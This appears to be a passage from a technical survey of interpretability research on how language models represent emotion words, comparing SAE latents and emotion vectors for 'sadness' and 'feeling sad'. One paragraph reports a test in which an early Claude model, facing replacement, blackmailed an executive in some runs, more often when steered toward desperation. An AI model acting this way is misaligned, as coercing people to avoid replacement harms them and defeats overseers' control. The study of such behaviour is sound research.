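This happened with letters at the start of words. In an SAE with 512 latents, one latent covered nearly all words beginning with "a". With 2,048 latents, the best general latent was still active on all words beginning with "ah", but on only 24% of those with "ab", 34% with "ap" and 39% with "as", which had latents of their own. With 131,072, a general latent was active on at least 93% of each group, alongside narrower latents. The limit on active latents per text also changed, from 32 in the smallest SAEs to 128 in the largest. When the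 smaller SAEs also used 128, the general latent no longer disappeared at intermediate sizes. A tight limit on active latents may therefore cause more splitting than the size of the dictionary does.

If a single emotion feature underlies both expressions, the theory implies that "sadness" and "feeling sad" share a latent in small SAEs but may not in medium ones. In very large SAEs that allow enough active latents, they would share one again, and extra latents would represent the grammar. The latents specific to each expression should also stop resembling each other as the dictionary grows. For the letter pairs, the median cosine similarity fell from 0.144 with 32,768 latents to 0.008 with 131,072. Bricken and colleagues' conjecture instead implies that latents for related true features remain similar at any dictionary size.

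The return of a general latent seems to contradict Dorrell's rule that no latent is active only when another one is, but that rule assumes an L1 penalty, which favours one active latent over two. The atomic theory instead caps the number of active latents without rewarding the use of fewer. It also considers only dictionaries whose latents stay distinguishable, meaning that $\sqrt{1-c}$ is at least some fixed constant for any two latents with cosine $c$. This excludes the endless splitting that Dorrell's analysis allows. Whether a general sadness latent returns may therefore depend on the training method, and the Claude SAEs, which used an L1 penalty, are not the best place to look for it.

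The true-list view has two other gaps. The experiments on persistence used embedding models, and a test on the intermediate activations that most SAE research studies is still to come. There is also no sign yet that growth leads to a complete list. In a fit that Shi and colleagues cite for one layer of Gemma 2 9B, the share of variance that an SAE with $m$ latents leaves unexplained is

$$0.186 + 2.708\,m^{-0.317}$$

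That is about 31% for 16,384 latents and 22% for a million, with an extrapolated lower limit of 18.6%. Another kind of dictionary might do better, but this limit suggests that ordinary SAEs miss something that adding more latents won't capture.

Another interpretation of splitting is that several levels of detail are real. Researchers could use a small dictionary to find broad kinds of behaviour and a large one to study the distinctions within them, as Bricken and colleagues did with base64. If "sadness" and "feeling sad" shared a latent in the small dictionary but had separate latents in the large one, both descriptions would be correct.

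Bussmann and Leask found that one latent for weekdays in their smallest GPT-2 SAE corresponded to latents for individual days, and a few that covered several days, in their SAE with 49,152 latents. The direction of the general latent was close to the average of the single-day ones. A reader of their report asked whether such latents are alternatives, like the branches of a classification, or mark out a continuous space, as red, green and blue do for colours, and proposed checking how often they are active together. This check is nearly useless on the expressions "sadness" and "feeling sad" themselves, because they do not fall on the same token. Phrases in between, such as "feeling a deep sadness", would be more informative. If both latents are partly active there, the model may not have a sharp boundary between the two.

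When a larger dictionary splits a concept into several latents, the split alone is not evidence that the model draws the finer distinction. Dorrell argues that splitting is not evidence that a network lacks broad categories either. The varieties of "the" are more convincing than most splits because they led to different predictions. If the latents for "sadness" and "feeling sad" had the same effect after accounting for grammar, the finer distinction would be one of word form.

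Leask and colleagues doubt that any one dictionary size is right and recommend choosing the size to suit the task. In one test, they used the single most useful latent of each GPT-2 SAE to classify texts, for example by the sentiment of a product review or the language of a passage. The best size varied across the eight datasets. In another test, they removed the latents for one category and measured whether this affected only that category. Larger SAEs tended to do worse, though not at every increase in size. Latents in very large SAEs also tend to be less reliable on new examples of what they seem to represent.

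This view implies that there is no single correct number of latents for near-synonyms. Someone who wants to detect distress in messages would choose a dictionary in which "sadness" and "feeling sad" share a latent, while someone studying how a model chooses between a noun and an adjective would want one that separates them. This advice is sensible, but it is compatible with any result for any pair, so it cannot explain why some pairs separate in smaller dictionaries than others. Leask and colleagues say they are unsure whether canonical units exist. They studied only two language models, and none of their SAEs were as large as those for Claude.

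Researchers could narrow the dispute by extending the earlier test of "sadness" and "feeling sad" to try several limits on the number of active latents at each dictionary size. If a shared latent survives or returns whenever the limit is high, that would support the atomic theory. If the two expressions settle into similar but separate latents that stop changing, that would support Bricken and colleagues' conjecture. If the latents keep dividing as the dictionary grows, whatever the limit, the number of latents for the pair depends mainly on the dictionary size the researcher chose.

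## Sadness, grief and other emotion words

English has dozens of words for unhappy states, from "gloomy" to "grief-stricken", and many overlap in meaning. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotion words. For each of 171 words, including "happy", "sad" and "desperate", they computed a single direction from the model's activations, which they called an emotion vector. They did not look for SAE latents.

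### How to compute an emotion vector

For each word, Claude wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, such as a coach who has to cut a player from the team. This gave 1,200 stories per word and about 205,000 in total. Each story had to follow a character feeling the emotion but could not use the word itself or its direct synonyms, so the stories about sadness convey it through behaviour, bodily sensations and circumstances. In one of them, the coach's chest feels hollow as she watches through a glass door while the girl she has to drop runs passing drills.

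The researchers then ran the stories through the model and averaged its activations over all tokens from the fiftieth onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. If $m_e$ is the average for all stories about emotion $e$, the emotion vector is

$$v_e = m_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'} m_{e'}$$

Subtracting the average over all emotions removes what the stories have in common, such as being about people. Finally, the researchers removed the directions along which activations vary most in emotionless dialogues, enough to account for half the variance. Most of their results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

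Since the stories leave out the emotion words, the vectors are unlikely to represent a spelling or a part of speech. The "sad" vector still directly raises the model's scores for related nouns, adjectives and verbs: "grief", "tears", "lonely", "crying" and "mour", the beginning of "mourn". The vectors also respond to situations described without naming the emotion. When a user reported feeling great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asked for more, the "terrified" vector was more active in later layers if the dose was 8,000 mg than if it was 1,000 mg. Claude therefore seems to represent emotions in a way that depends little on how a text expresses them. If that holds for sadness, "sadness" and "feeling sad" should share at least this representation.

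### Clusters of emotion words

Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors for synonyms cluster together and that the vector for sadness lies near the one for grief, while those for joy and sadness have a negative cosine similarity. They also sorted the emotion vectors with k-means, which divides vectors into a chosen number of groups so that each vector is close to its group's average. With the number set to ten, they got the following groups, which Claude named.

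| Cluster | Number of words | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Exuberant Joy | 20 | happy, excited, thrilled |
| Peaceful Contentment | 9 | calm, relaxed, at ease |
| Compassionate Gratitude | 15 | grateful, thankful, loving |
| Competitive Pride | 9 | proud, smug, vengeful |
| Playful Amusement | 2 | amused, playful |
| Depleted Disengagement | 15 | bored, depressed, weary |
| Vigilant Suspicion | 3 | paranoid, suspicious, vigilant |
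| Hostile Anger | 25 | angry, mad, furious |
| Fear and Overwhelm | 41 | afraid, scared, upset |
| Despair and Shame | 32 | sad, lonely, guilty |

Sofroniew and colleagues list "sad" in the Despair and Shame cluster with 31 other words. Five of them describe low mood ("unhappy", "miserable", "gloomy", "melancholy" and "dispirited"), and four concern loss or absence ("grief-stricken", "heartbroken", "lonely" and "nostalgic"). The largest group is about guilt and shame: "guilty", "ashamed", "sorry", "remorseful", "regretful", "self-critical", "humiliated" and "worthless". "Trapped", "stuck", "desperate", "vulnerable" and "dependent" suggest helplessness, while "hurt", "bitter", "jealous" and "envious" usually describe feelings toward other people. The other five are "troubled", "tormented", "brooding", "reflective" and "infatuated".

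Some of these words are near-synonyms of "sad", but "infatuated" and "envious" aren't. "Depressed", which many people would put next to "sad", is in a different cluster, with "sleepy" and "lazy". The researchers chose the number of clusters, and a different number would have produced different boundaries. Being in the same cluster is therefore weak evidence that the model represents two words as near-synonyms.

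The researchers also used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors differs most. The first direction accounts for 26% of the variance among the emotion vectors and runs from unpleasant emotions to pleasant ones, a scale psychologists call valence. The second accounts for 15% and roughly follows arousal, or how intense an emotion is. For the 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier psychological study, positions along the first direction correlated with valence ratings at 0.81, and positions along the second correlated with arousal ratings at 0.66. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, and expect that a much simpler model of word meaning would show a similar structure. Valence and arousal are of little use for telling near-synonyms apart, because near-synonyms tend to be about equally pleasant and equally intense. Any difference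 between "sad" and "unhappy" would more likely be in the remaining 59% of the variance.

### Why 171 vectors are not 171 features

The study produced 171 emotion vectors because its method makes one vector for each word on a list of 171. If "sad" and "unhappy" meant exactly the same thing to Claude, each would still have its own vector, and the two would differ slightly because they come from different stories. The study therefore doesn't show that Claude has 171 separate emotion features, although *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* (Glover, 2026) describes the vectors as "171 features corresponding to distinct emotional states".

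A single emotion vector can also combine many features. Suppose, as in the usual picture of superposition, that each activation is a sum of feature directions $W_i$ with strengths $x_i$. Leaving aside the last clean-up step, the emotion vector is then

$$v_e = \sum_i \left(\bar{x}_{i,e} - \bar{x}_i\right) W_i$$

where $\bar{x}_{i,e}$ is the average strength of feature $i$ in stories about emotion $e$, and $\bar{x}_i$ is its average over all emotions. Every feature that is stronger or weaker than usual in the stories contributes to the vector. A model with only two relevant features, one for loss and one for tiredness, could have different vectors for "sad", "gloomy", "grief-stricken" and "weary", as long as the stories for each word combined loss and tiredness in different proportions.

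Subtracting the average also makes the similarities depend on which words are on the list. "Sad" and "grief-stricken" have similar vectors because they differ from joy, anger and the rest in much the same way. If they had been the only two words on the list, the average would have been halfway between them, so their vectors would have pointed in opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −1. Joy and sadness likewise have a negative similarity because they lie on opposite sides of the average emotion. The directions of SAE latents involve no such subtraction, and latents for opposite concepts don't seem to have negative similarities. In an informal test on 20 pairs of opposites in Gemma 2 2B, latents with opposite labels were on average about as similar as random pairs.

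Splitting the stories by topic could help show whether the vectors for "sad" and "unhappy" differ because the model distinguishes the words or only because their stories happen to differ. Researchers would divide the "sad" stories into two halves with different topics, compute a vector from each half, and do the same for "unhappy". If the two "sad" vectors are no more similar to each other than to the "unhappy" vectors, the test gives no evidence that the model distinguishes the two words.

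However, this method can't compare "sadness" with "feeling sad". Every story is about a character who is feeling something, so all 171 vectors represent emotions that somebody has, and none represents sadness as a topic, as in "sadness often follows a loss". The list contains both "hope" and "hopeful", which ended up in the same cluster, but the stories were supposed to contain neither word. The result concerns hopeful characters, and we can learn little from it about how Claude processes the noun and the adjective.

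### Whether close neighbours have different effects

Two similar vectors may still affect the model's behaviour differently. Sofroniew and colleagues tested such effects by steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activations while it processes or writes text. In one experiment, a user asked "How does he feel?" and Claude's answer began with "He feels". Steering with each of twelve emotion vectors made that emotion's word more likely and the other eleven less likely overall. When the question was "How do you feel?" and the answer began with "I feel", the effects were less specific. The "desperate" vector, for example, also made "angry", "guilty", "afraid" and "nervous" more likely.

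"Sad" and "desperate" both belong to the Despair and Shame cluster, but steering towards them had opposite effects in a test of blackmail. In the test, Claude plays an AI assistant at a company and learns from emails that another system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Steering towards "desperate" raised this to 72%, while steering towards "sad" or "happy" lowered it. This suggests that the model does not treat all the words in the cluster alike.

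"Sad" and "desperate" are hardly near-synonyms, since desperate people are much more likely to take drastic action. The closest pair among the twelve emotions in the first experiment is probably "afraid" and "nervous", both from the Fear and Overwhelm cluster, but they are less close in meaning than "sad" and "unhappy". The "afraid" vector directly makes "panic" and "terror" more likely outputs, while the "nervous" vector does the same for "nervous" and "anxiety". Both make "trem", as in "tremble", more likely. These differences in intensity roughly match the words' dictionary definitions.

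Another experiment measured which activities Claude prefers by making it choose between pairs of them and calculating an Elo rating for each activity. Steering with "blissful" while Claude processed an activity's description raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering depended on how closely the emotion vector's activation was related to Claude's unsteered preferences. That relationship mostly followed the emotion's valence, or how pleasant it is, with a correlation of 0.76. Near-synonyms would probably have similar effects in this experiment because they are about equally pleasant, even if the model distinguished them in other ways.

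Claude's activations also contain several directions for the same emotion. The researchers computed separate vectors for the speaker's emotion and the listener's emotion, using dialogues in which each person had a randomly assigned emotion. The two vectors for a given emotion were nearly perpendicular. When the researchers steered with the vector for a sad speaker, Claude answered a simple greeting with despair. When they used the vector for a sad listener, it asked, "How can you endure that kind of pain?"

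A third set of vectors came from dialogues in which someone hides an emotion. These had very low cosine similarities with the story-based vectors for the same emotions. In one test, a friend offered to help David after his grandmother died. Without steering, the model had David say he felt lost without his grandmother, but when it was steered towards hidden sadness, he said he was fine and just needed to be alone.

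Claude's activations therefore distinguish sadness by who has it and whether that person shows it. These distinctions don't depend on vocabulary, since "sad" could describe all three cases. They could still affect the comparison between "sadness" and "feeling sad", because "feeling sad" always describes someone's state and "sadness" need not. Any test of the pair should use sentences in which the same person has the emotion and shows it equally openly.

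### "Feeling sad" and "not feeling sad"

Negation helps separate a response to a word from a response to its meaning. "I'm feeling sad" and "I'm not feeling sad" contain the same emotion word but describe different states. Sofroniew and colleagues compared such sentences for a range of emotions and measured how active the matching emotion vector was at each layer.

In early layers, the vector was about equally active on the emotion word whether or not the sentence negated it. By the late layers, it was nearly inactive in the negated sentences but still strongly active in the others, so the later layers take the whole phrase into account, not just the word. The timing varied by token. At "now", the last word of the user's statement, even early layers distinguished negated sentences from the others. At the colon that introduces Claude's reply, the emotion and the effect of the negation both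 appeared only in later layers.

The same progression appeared in longer passages. In two versions of one passage, a user says that things have been "really hard" or "really good" in their marriage, then describes plans for an anniversary party in identical words. In early layers, the two versions differed mainly at "hard" and "good". In late layers, the difference persisted through the description of the party and was especially clear just before Claude's reply. In another set of 16 scenarios, two people had different emotions, and a later sentence referred back to each of them. In later layers, a word such as "her" activated the vector for that person's emotion, although the word itself expresses no emotion.

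These results suggest that whether "sadness" and "feeling sad" have separate features depends on the layer. An SAE trained on an early layer might have a latent that is active on "sad" in "feeling sad", "not feeling sad" and "a sad excuse", and different latents for "sadness". An SAE trained on a later layer is more likely to have a latent that is active for descriptions of sad people, whichever word is used, though it may be most active on a pronoun or at the end of the sentence. Someone who looked only at the emotion word in an early layer would probably underestimate how much the two expressions share.

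Negated sentences would also be useful controls for such a test. A latent that is equally active on "feeling sad" and "not feeling sad" is probably responding to the word or the topic. If it is active on "sadness" and "feeling sad" but inactive on "not feeling sad" and "without any sadness", it more likely represents the emotion.

### Emotion latents in open models

Emotion vectors can't show whether an SAE would give two words the same latents, so that has to be tested on SAEs. An informal test on GPT-2 Small used five short sentences for each emotion and compared the three latents with the highest average activation on the emotion word. "Happy" and "excited" shared one of the three, which might represent pleasant feelings in general, and "sad" shared none with either. These results are preliminary because five sentences per word are very few and the top three latents leave out most of those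 active on a token.

Larger studies of open models report anything from heavy overlap between emotions to none at all. This is largely because they select latents differently.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, used the broadest selection. They studied 26 emotions in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B with published SAEs. For each emotion, they started with words that people associate with its name and kept up to ten whose active latents were most similar to the name's. For "joy", these could include "joyful" and "joyous". They then counted every latent active on any of the kept words.

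In a Gemma SAE with about 16,000 latents, this gave an average of 1,277 latents per emotion but only 8,249 distinct latents across all 26 emotions, so each belonged to about four emotions on average. In a deeper layer, the average was about seven. But the combined set includes about half of the SAE's latents, and few of them can be specifically about emotions. Many probably respond to spelling, parts of speech or general topics. Emotion words therefore share many latents, but the shared latents may not represent emotions.

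Wu and colleagues also tested how well a simple classifier could identify a word's emotion from its active latents. For English words in the 16,000-latent Gemma SAE, accuracy was 68%, against about 4% for guessing. With the larger SAE for the same layer, it fell to 52%. Accuracy was lower with the larger of two SAEs in all six English comparisons, which covered three layers in each model. Larger dictionaries could have this effect by giving related words more latents of their own, because new words would then share fewer latents with the words used to train the classifier. But the drop doesn't prove splitting, because the larger SAEs usually gave the classifier more latents to learn from with about the same number of words, which can also lower accuracy. The choice of words also depended on the SAE.

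Glover used a narrower selection in Gemma 3 1B, comparing one text for each of eight emotions with eight neutral texts. In a late layer, 310 latents were strongly active on emotional text and almost inactive on neutral text. The passage about grief activated latents for loss, absence, loneliness, memory, love and physical heaviness, rather than a single grief latent. The emotions' full latent patterns were very similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.88. When Glover added an emotion's full pattern back into the model, the shared latents dominated and the output was the same for every emotion. Keeping only the 50 latents that differed most from the average produced distinct effects. But with only one text per emotion, some of those latents may have represented the events in the story.

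In *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?*, Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026) selected latents by their effects. They studied anger, joy, sadness, fear, surprise and disgust in seven Gemma and Llama models, using 9,870 texts whose writers had named their own emotion. Each prompt presented a text and ended with "the emotion implied is:". At the prompt's last token, they first looked for latents that were active in at least 1% of the texts and ranked in the top 10% by average activation for an emotion. They then set each of these latents to zero and measured how the scores for the six emotion words changed.

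A latent that affects all six scores equally says little about any one emotion. To find the more specific ones, the researchers calculated the share $p_e$ of each latent's total effect that fell on emotion $e$, and from these shares the normalised entropy

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log 6}\sum_e p_e \log p_e$$

This measure is 0 if a latent affects only one emotion's score and 1 if it affects all six equally. They kept the latents with low values, ranked them by effect, and stopped when removing more of them together made little further difference. On average, this left 251 latents per model, or 3.3 per emotion in each layer.

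The overlap between emotions was small. Shu and colleagues measured this overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of shared latents divided by the number of distinct latents in the two sets combined. The index would be 0.2 for "happy" and "excited" in the GPT-2 test, where one of five distinct latents was shared. The highest average was 0.12, for anger and disgust, followed by 0.05 for joy and surprise. But the researchers had already excluded latents that affect many emotions, which keeps the overlap low. Latents for anger and disgust also tended to be active on the same texts, with a correlation of 0.48 between the average activations of the two sets.

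*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026), a study of a model that generates speech, reports that no two emotions shared any of their six most selective latents. The paper notes that selecting latents differently might reveal some overlap. Controlling happiness took fewer latents than controlling sadness or anger, which suggests that the number of latents for an emotion varies even within one SAE.

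Shu and colleagues' results on sadness are the most relevant to near-synonyms. Sadness depended on more latents than fear did, each with a weaker effect. The researchers grouped texts by which latents were active to see whether the latents represented different kinds of sadness. In some models, joy divided into social joy and joy at achievements, and disgust into physical and moral disgust. Sadness was harder to divide. Most of its groups overlapped on the theme of loss, which included bereavement, separation and absence.

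This suggests that grief and other kinds of sadness share latents, but the method could have missed a difference between them. The model could choose from only six words, and the researchers selected latents by their effects on those words, so they would not have selected a latent that made "grief" more likely but left "sadness" unchanged. They also measured latents only at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to name an emotion. Latents there may represent the upcoming answer "sadness" more than the words the writer used.

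### Steering and ablation with emotion latents

The selected sets are small, but they strongly affect the model's answers. In Gemma 2 9B, removing an emotion's latents from one of the earliest layers where they appear changed fewer than 20% of the correct answers, while removing them from one of the last layers changed up to about 80%. Shu and colleagues also copied latent activations from texts about one emotion into texts about another. Fear latents changed the answer to their own emotion most often, followed by sadness latents. Disgust and anger share few of the selected latents, but disgust latents often changed the answer to "anger" instead of "disgust", so low overlap doesn't guarantee separate effects.

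The 251 latents per model are also not independent features. When the researchers removed an emotion's latents from one layer but restored the selected latents in the next layer to their usual values, much of the lost effect returned (73% to 105% for fear and 51% to 75% for disgust). The latents in successive layers seem to pass on much of the same information, so one emotion feature can appear as a series of latents.

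Shu and colleagues multiplied the activations of disgust latents by about eight, which raised the average F1 for recognising disgust from roughly 0.4 to 0.6 and had little effect on most other emotions. Doing the same to surprise latents made recognition worse for nearly every emotion, because those latents were also weakly active on texts about other emotions. Learning a separate multiplier for each latent worked better, raising the average F1 across all six emotions from 0.60 to 0.70.

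The gain was similar, from 0.54 to 0.65, after the researchers removed every text with words or two-word phrases that revealed the emotion. The selected latents therefore do more than respond to obvious emotion words. Similarly, vectors computed in Claude from stories without emotion words still represent the emotions those words name.

Wu and colleagues used a mathematical method to narrow their much larger sets of latents to those that mattered most across an emotion's words. This left about 40 latents per emotion in Gemma and about 4 in Llama. They steered the models with combinations of these latents and asked them to write a sentence around each of 400 neutral words. The stronger the steering, the more often a separate classifier recognised the intended emotion in the sentences. But because each emotion's latents were selected across several related words, the experiment can't show whether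 "joy" and "joyful" would have had different effects. The number of latents also reveals little about an emotion itself, since it varies with the model, the layer and the SAE, as the difference between 40 and 4 illustrates.

### No direct test of "sadness" and "feeling sad"

None of these studies compares "sadness" with "feeling sad". Wu and colleagues came closest, as they recorded the latents for nouns and adjectives separately, but they combined them before counting.

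"Sadness" and "feeling sad" probably activate a common representation of the emotion from the middle layers onwards, since Claude has one that is activated by emotion words and by stories that don't contain them. The two expressions probably have less in common in early layers. An SAE would then most likely give them partly overlapping sets of latents, with some for loss or low mood in both sets and others specific to one expression. This is a prediction from related experiments, and the SAE could still divide the shared representation between separate latents through splitting or absorption.

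Emotion vectors would allow a quick first test that doesn't need an SAE. Researchers could take the matched sentences from the procedure described earlier, along with negated sentences such as "She was free of sadness" and "She was not feeling sad", and measure how active the "sad" vector is at each layer, both at the emotion word and at the end of the sentence. If "sadness" and "feeling sad" activate the vector equally from some layer on, and the negated sentences no longer activate it, that layer is a good place to look for a shared latent. If "sadness" activates it much less than "feeling sad" even in late layers, the researchers should repeat the test with sentences that make it equally clear who is sad. Only a difference that remains would suggest that the model represents the emotion itself differently for the two expressions.

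## Word form, grammatical role and added words

The differences in wording and grammar between "sadness" and "feeling sad" could change which latents are active even though the emotion is the same. Experiments on other kinds of words indicate roughly how large these effects are.

### Latents for parts of speech

In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) looked for latents that represent nouns, verbs and other parts of speech in Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. They used an SAE with 131,072 latents for layer 30, near the model's output. Their text contained about 250,000 English words and punctuation marks, each labelled with one of 17 parts of speech.

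For each part of speech, they trained a classifier to identify its words from the active latents, with a penalty that pushed most of the classifier's weights to zero. They then ranked the latents by weight and counted how many they needed, starting from the top, for 95% of the words to activate at least one. These latents form the group for that part of speech.

| Part of speech | Latents with a non-zero weight | Latents in the group | Groups active on an average word |
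|---|---|---|---|
| Noun | 10,043 | 34 | 2.8 |
| Verb | 7,404 | 52 | 3.1 |
| Adjective | 8,877 | 81 | 3.1 |
| Determiner ("the", "a") | 2,647 | 11 | 2.8 |
| Coordinating conjunction ("and", "or") | 645 | 4 | 3.7 |

(The last two columns follow from percentages and scores that Bondielli and colleagues report.)

There is no single noun latent or adjective latent. One latent had by far the largest weight for verbs, but none stood out for adjectives. The 17 groups together contain 498 latents, 12% of which belong to more than one group. A classifier using only these 498 labelled 89% of the words correctly, about the same as one using every latent.

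The groups also overlap in which words activate them. The last column of the table counts a group as active if at least one of its latents is active. By that count, an average noun activates the noun group and nearly two others. Adjective latents were often active on nouns, even in sentences with no adjective, such as "There is a dog". Adding "loyal" before "dog" activated more of them. In simple test sentences like these, the correct group was active on 94% of words. However, only 19% of the active groups matched the word's part of speech, partly because some latents activate on the first word of any sentence.

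Bondielli and colleagues tested whether a group is just a collection of latents for individual words. They gave each word a random part of speech and retrained the classifiers, which labelled 54% of the words correctly, compared with 88% for the real labels. Classifiers that only memorised words should have learned both sets of labels equally well, so the researchers conclude that word identity plays a minor role.

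That conclusion seems too strong. A classifier that used the model's input embeddings, which contain no information about the surrounding sentence, also reached 88%. Most English words have a usual part of speech, so the latents might respond to words that are normally nouns, whatever their role in the sentence. Bondielli and colleagues attribute the small groups for determiners and conjunctions largely to the small number of such words. The two explanations are hard to distinguish for "sadness" and "sad", because "sadness" is always a noun and "sad" is nearly always an adjective.

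### What this predicts for "sadness" and "sad"

If these words behave typically, "sadness" will activate at least one latent from the noun group and "sad" at least one from the adjective group. The groups overlap, so some of these latents will be active on both words. "Feeling" will add latents from the verb group at its own token. "Sadness" and "feeling sad" should therefore differ in some grammatical latents, even if they share every latent for the emotion.

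The result also depends on which token researchers examine. Bondielli and colleagues used the first token of words that have several. If a tokenizer splits "sadness" into "sad" and "ness", this method would examine only "sad", before the model has processed the ending that makes the word a noun, and would miss most of the grammatical difference. The last token is a better place to make the comparison because, as described earlier, models tend to assemble a split word there.

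Layer 30 might exaggerate the role of grammar because it is so close to the output, where the activation has to determine which words can come next. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) studied latents in Gemma 2 2B that are active on more than a tenth of all tokens. In early layers, many of these latents tracked structure, such as the position within a sentence, while in the middle layers more of them followed the topic. In the last layers, they mainly affected the output. One of these, for example, was active on 16% of tokens and mainly changed the scores of words starting with R.

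Dense latents complicate counts of shared latents because two unrelated words can easily share several of them. Some dense latents track parts of speech. They aren't simply errors of the SAE, because when Sun and colleagues removed the directions of the dense latents from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on the rest, it learned hardly any dense latents.

Grammatical latents also appear in early and middle layers. Bondielli and colleagues repeated their analysis at layers 2 and 15 and needed about as many latents in total (530 and 501, compared with 498 at layer 30). The groups were most specific to their own categories at layer 15. The amount of other information in the activation may change with depth, but they did not measure this.

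In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) trained two kinds of probe on the activations of 25 models. One identified a word's inflection, such as the past tense in "walked" and "jumped". The other identified the dictionary word, such as "walk" for both "walk" and "walked". In English, the inflection probes were right for about 90% to 100% of words at every layer. The dictionary-word probes started at 80% to 100% and became less accurate in later layers, so comparing near-synonyms in those layers might show relatively more about grammar and less about the particular word.

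The second result needs some caution. Probes that Li and Subramani trained on random labels did almost as well as their probes for dictionary words, which suggests that the dictionary-word probes mostly memorised word forms. Probes for inflection beat those trained on random labels by 40 to 60 percentage points. "Sadness" is also a separate word derived from "sad", not an inflection of it, and models might treat derived words differently.

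### What happens to "shovel" in "yellow shovel"

Added words, like grammar, can change a word's latents. Since a yellow shovel is still a shovel, one might expect "shovel" to keep its latents in "yellow shovel" and gain a few for the colour. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this with 200 nouns, adding up to five adjectives to each. The adjectives described colour, size, condition and similar properties, and every phrase was placed in the same sentence, "This is a …".

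They compared latent sets, meaning all the latents active on the tokens of the noun. Let $S(t_0)$ be the noun's latent set without adjectives and $S(t_k)$ its latent set with $k$ of them. The loss rate is the share of the original latents that are no longer active:

$$R_k = \frac{|S(t_0)\setminus S(t_k)|}{|S(t_0)|}$$

If 60 latents are active on "shovel" and 36 of them are still active on the same word in "yellow shovel", the loss rate is 40%, regardless of how many new latents become active.

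The loss rate was typically between 20% and 60%. With one adjective, it was lower in early layers and levelled off at around 50% in deep ones. Adding four more adjectives raised it by roughly another 20 percentage points, and the second adjective accounted for most of that increase. When Bolik and colleagues compared each phrase with the one before it in the chain, the first adjective usually caused the largest loss. Some of the lost latents may therefore respond to any noun that directly follows "a", rather than to shovels in particular. The pattern was similar in eight models, from GPT-2 Small to the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3.

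These models process text from left to right, so the activation at "shovel" can include information about "yellow" only if "yellow" comes first. In "a shovel that is yellow", the latents on "shovel" would be exactly the same as in "a shovel", and the information about the colour would appear at later tokens. Similarly, "feeling" can change the latents on "sad", but in "sadness that lasted all winter", the later words can't change the latents on "sadness". Comparing only the latents on "sad" and "sadness" would therefore mix a difference in meaning with a difference in the preceding words.

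Some of the loss is unavoidable in SAEs that keep a fixed number of latents active, such as TopK SAEs. If 64 latents are active on every token and the adjective brings in 10 new ones, 10 of the old ones have to drop out, a loss of 16%, even if the model represents the shovel exactly as before. But most of the SAEs in the study had no fixed limit for each token, and they lost many latents too.

### How the latents disappear

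A latent can become inactive because its direction is no longer noticeable in the activation or because something in the activation points the opposite way. Bolik and colleagues distinguished these cases by looking at the pre-activation, the number the encoder computes before setting low values to zero. A strongly negative value means that the activation points away from what the latent detects, while a value near zero means that the activation points only slightly, if at all, toward or away from it.

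They first applied the SAE for a given layer to the activations of earlier layers, to see whether the lost latents had been active there. In the middle layers of the smallest Gemma 3 model, about 60% of them had been active, mostly on the noun. At the layer where these latents disappeared, about 80% had a pre-activation near zero on the noun, and only a few had a strongly negative one. "Near zero" included values up to the threshold at which a latent becomes active, so some of these latents may have weakened only slightly.

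These results suggest that the model often still has the information earlier in its computation, and that adding "yellow" does not cancel "shovel". But in Mistral 7B, nearly all the lost latents that had been active earlier had strongly negative pre-activations, and GPT-2 Small showed no clear pattern. Many lost latents had never been active in earlier layers, and the pre-activations did not explain most of those.

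Feature absorption could explain part of the loss if "yellow shovel" activated a more specific latent that kept a more general one from activating. Bolik and colleagues doubt that absorption is the main cause, because the Gemma 3 SAEs, which were trained in a way meant to reduce it, had loss rates similar to those of the other SAEs. The comparison is inconclusive because the other SAEs were for different language models.

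They also tested interference as an explanation, in which added directions happen to push the activation below a latent's threshold. Adding random latent directions to a noun's activation removed many latents, and in some layers of the Gemma models it removed about as many as real adjectives did. But the losses did not grow with depth as they did with real adjectives, so interference is probably only part of the explanation.

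An SAE can use the same latents for features when they combine, at least in simple data. Bolik and colleagues tested this on a synthetic dataset whose features they had chosen. When the SAE had enough latents, the set of latents for two features together was nearly the same as the two features' separate sets combined. Real activations may not be such simple sums of features, or the features that make up "shovel" may change when an adjective comes before it. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

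Like any count of shared latents, the loss rate does not account for how strongly each latent activates. The lost latents could all be weakly active, while the few that carry most of the activation remain. Weighting each latent by its squared activation would help show whether this is the case. Automatically generated explanations predicted the lost latents' activations slightly less well than those of the surviving latents.

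### Latent sets and human categories

If latents represented concepts as people understand them, words for similar things should share more latents. Bolik and colleagues tested this by repeating the study in *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) with sets of latents instead of ordinary activations.

Shani and colleagues used data from 1970s psychology experiments in which people rated how well 1,049 items fit 34 categories. A robin, for example, is a more typical bird than a penguin. They grouped the items by the similarity of their vectors in more than 40 language models and compared these groups with the human categories, using adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance. The models' best layers averaged about 0.55, so the models broadly separated categories such as birds and furniture. They did much worse on typicality.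 For most models, the correlation between human ratings and an item's similarity to its category's name was below 0.2.

Bolik and colleagues measured similarity by the Jaccard index of two words' latent sets instead. For GPT-2 Small, the best agreement with human categories fell from 0.30 with ordinary activations to 0.22 with latent sets, and for Llama 3.1 8B it fell from 0.43 to 0.30. For Gemma 3, ordinary activations did slightly better in the two smallest versions, while the best of six SAEs did slightly better in the three largest. The overlap between latent sets had almost no consistent relation to human typicality ratings and was more closely related to the similarity of the model's own activations.

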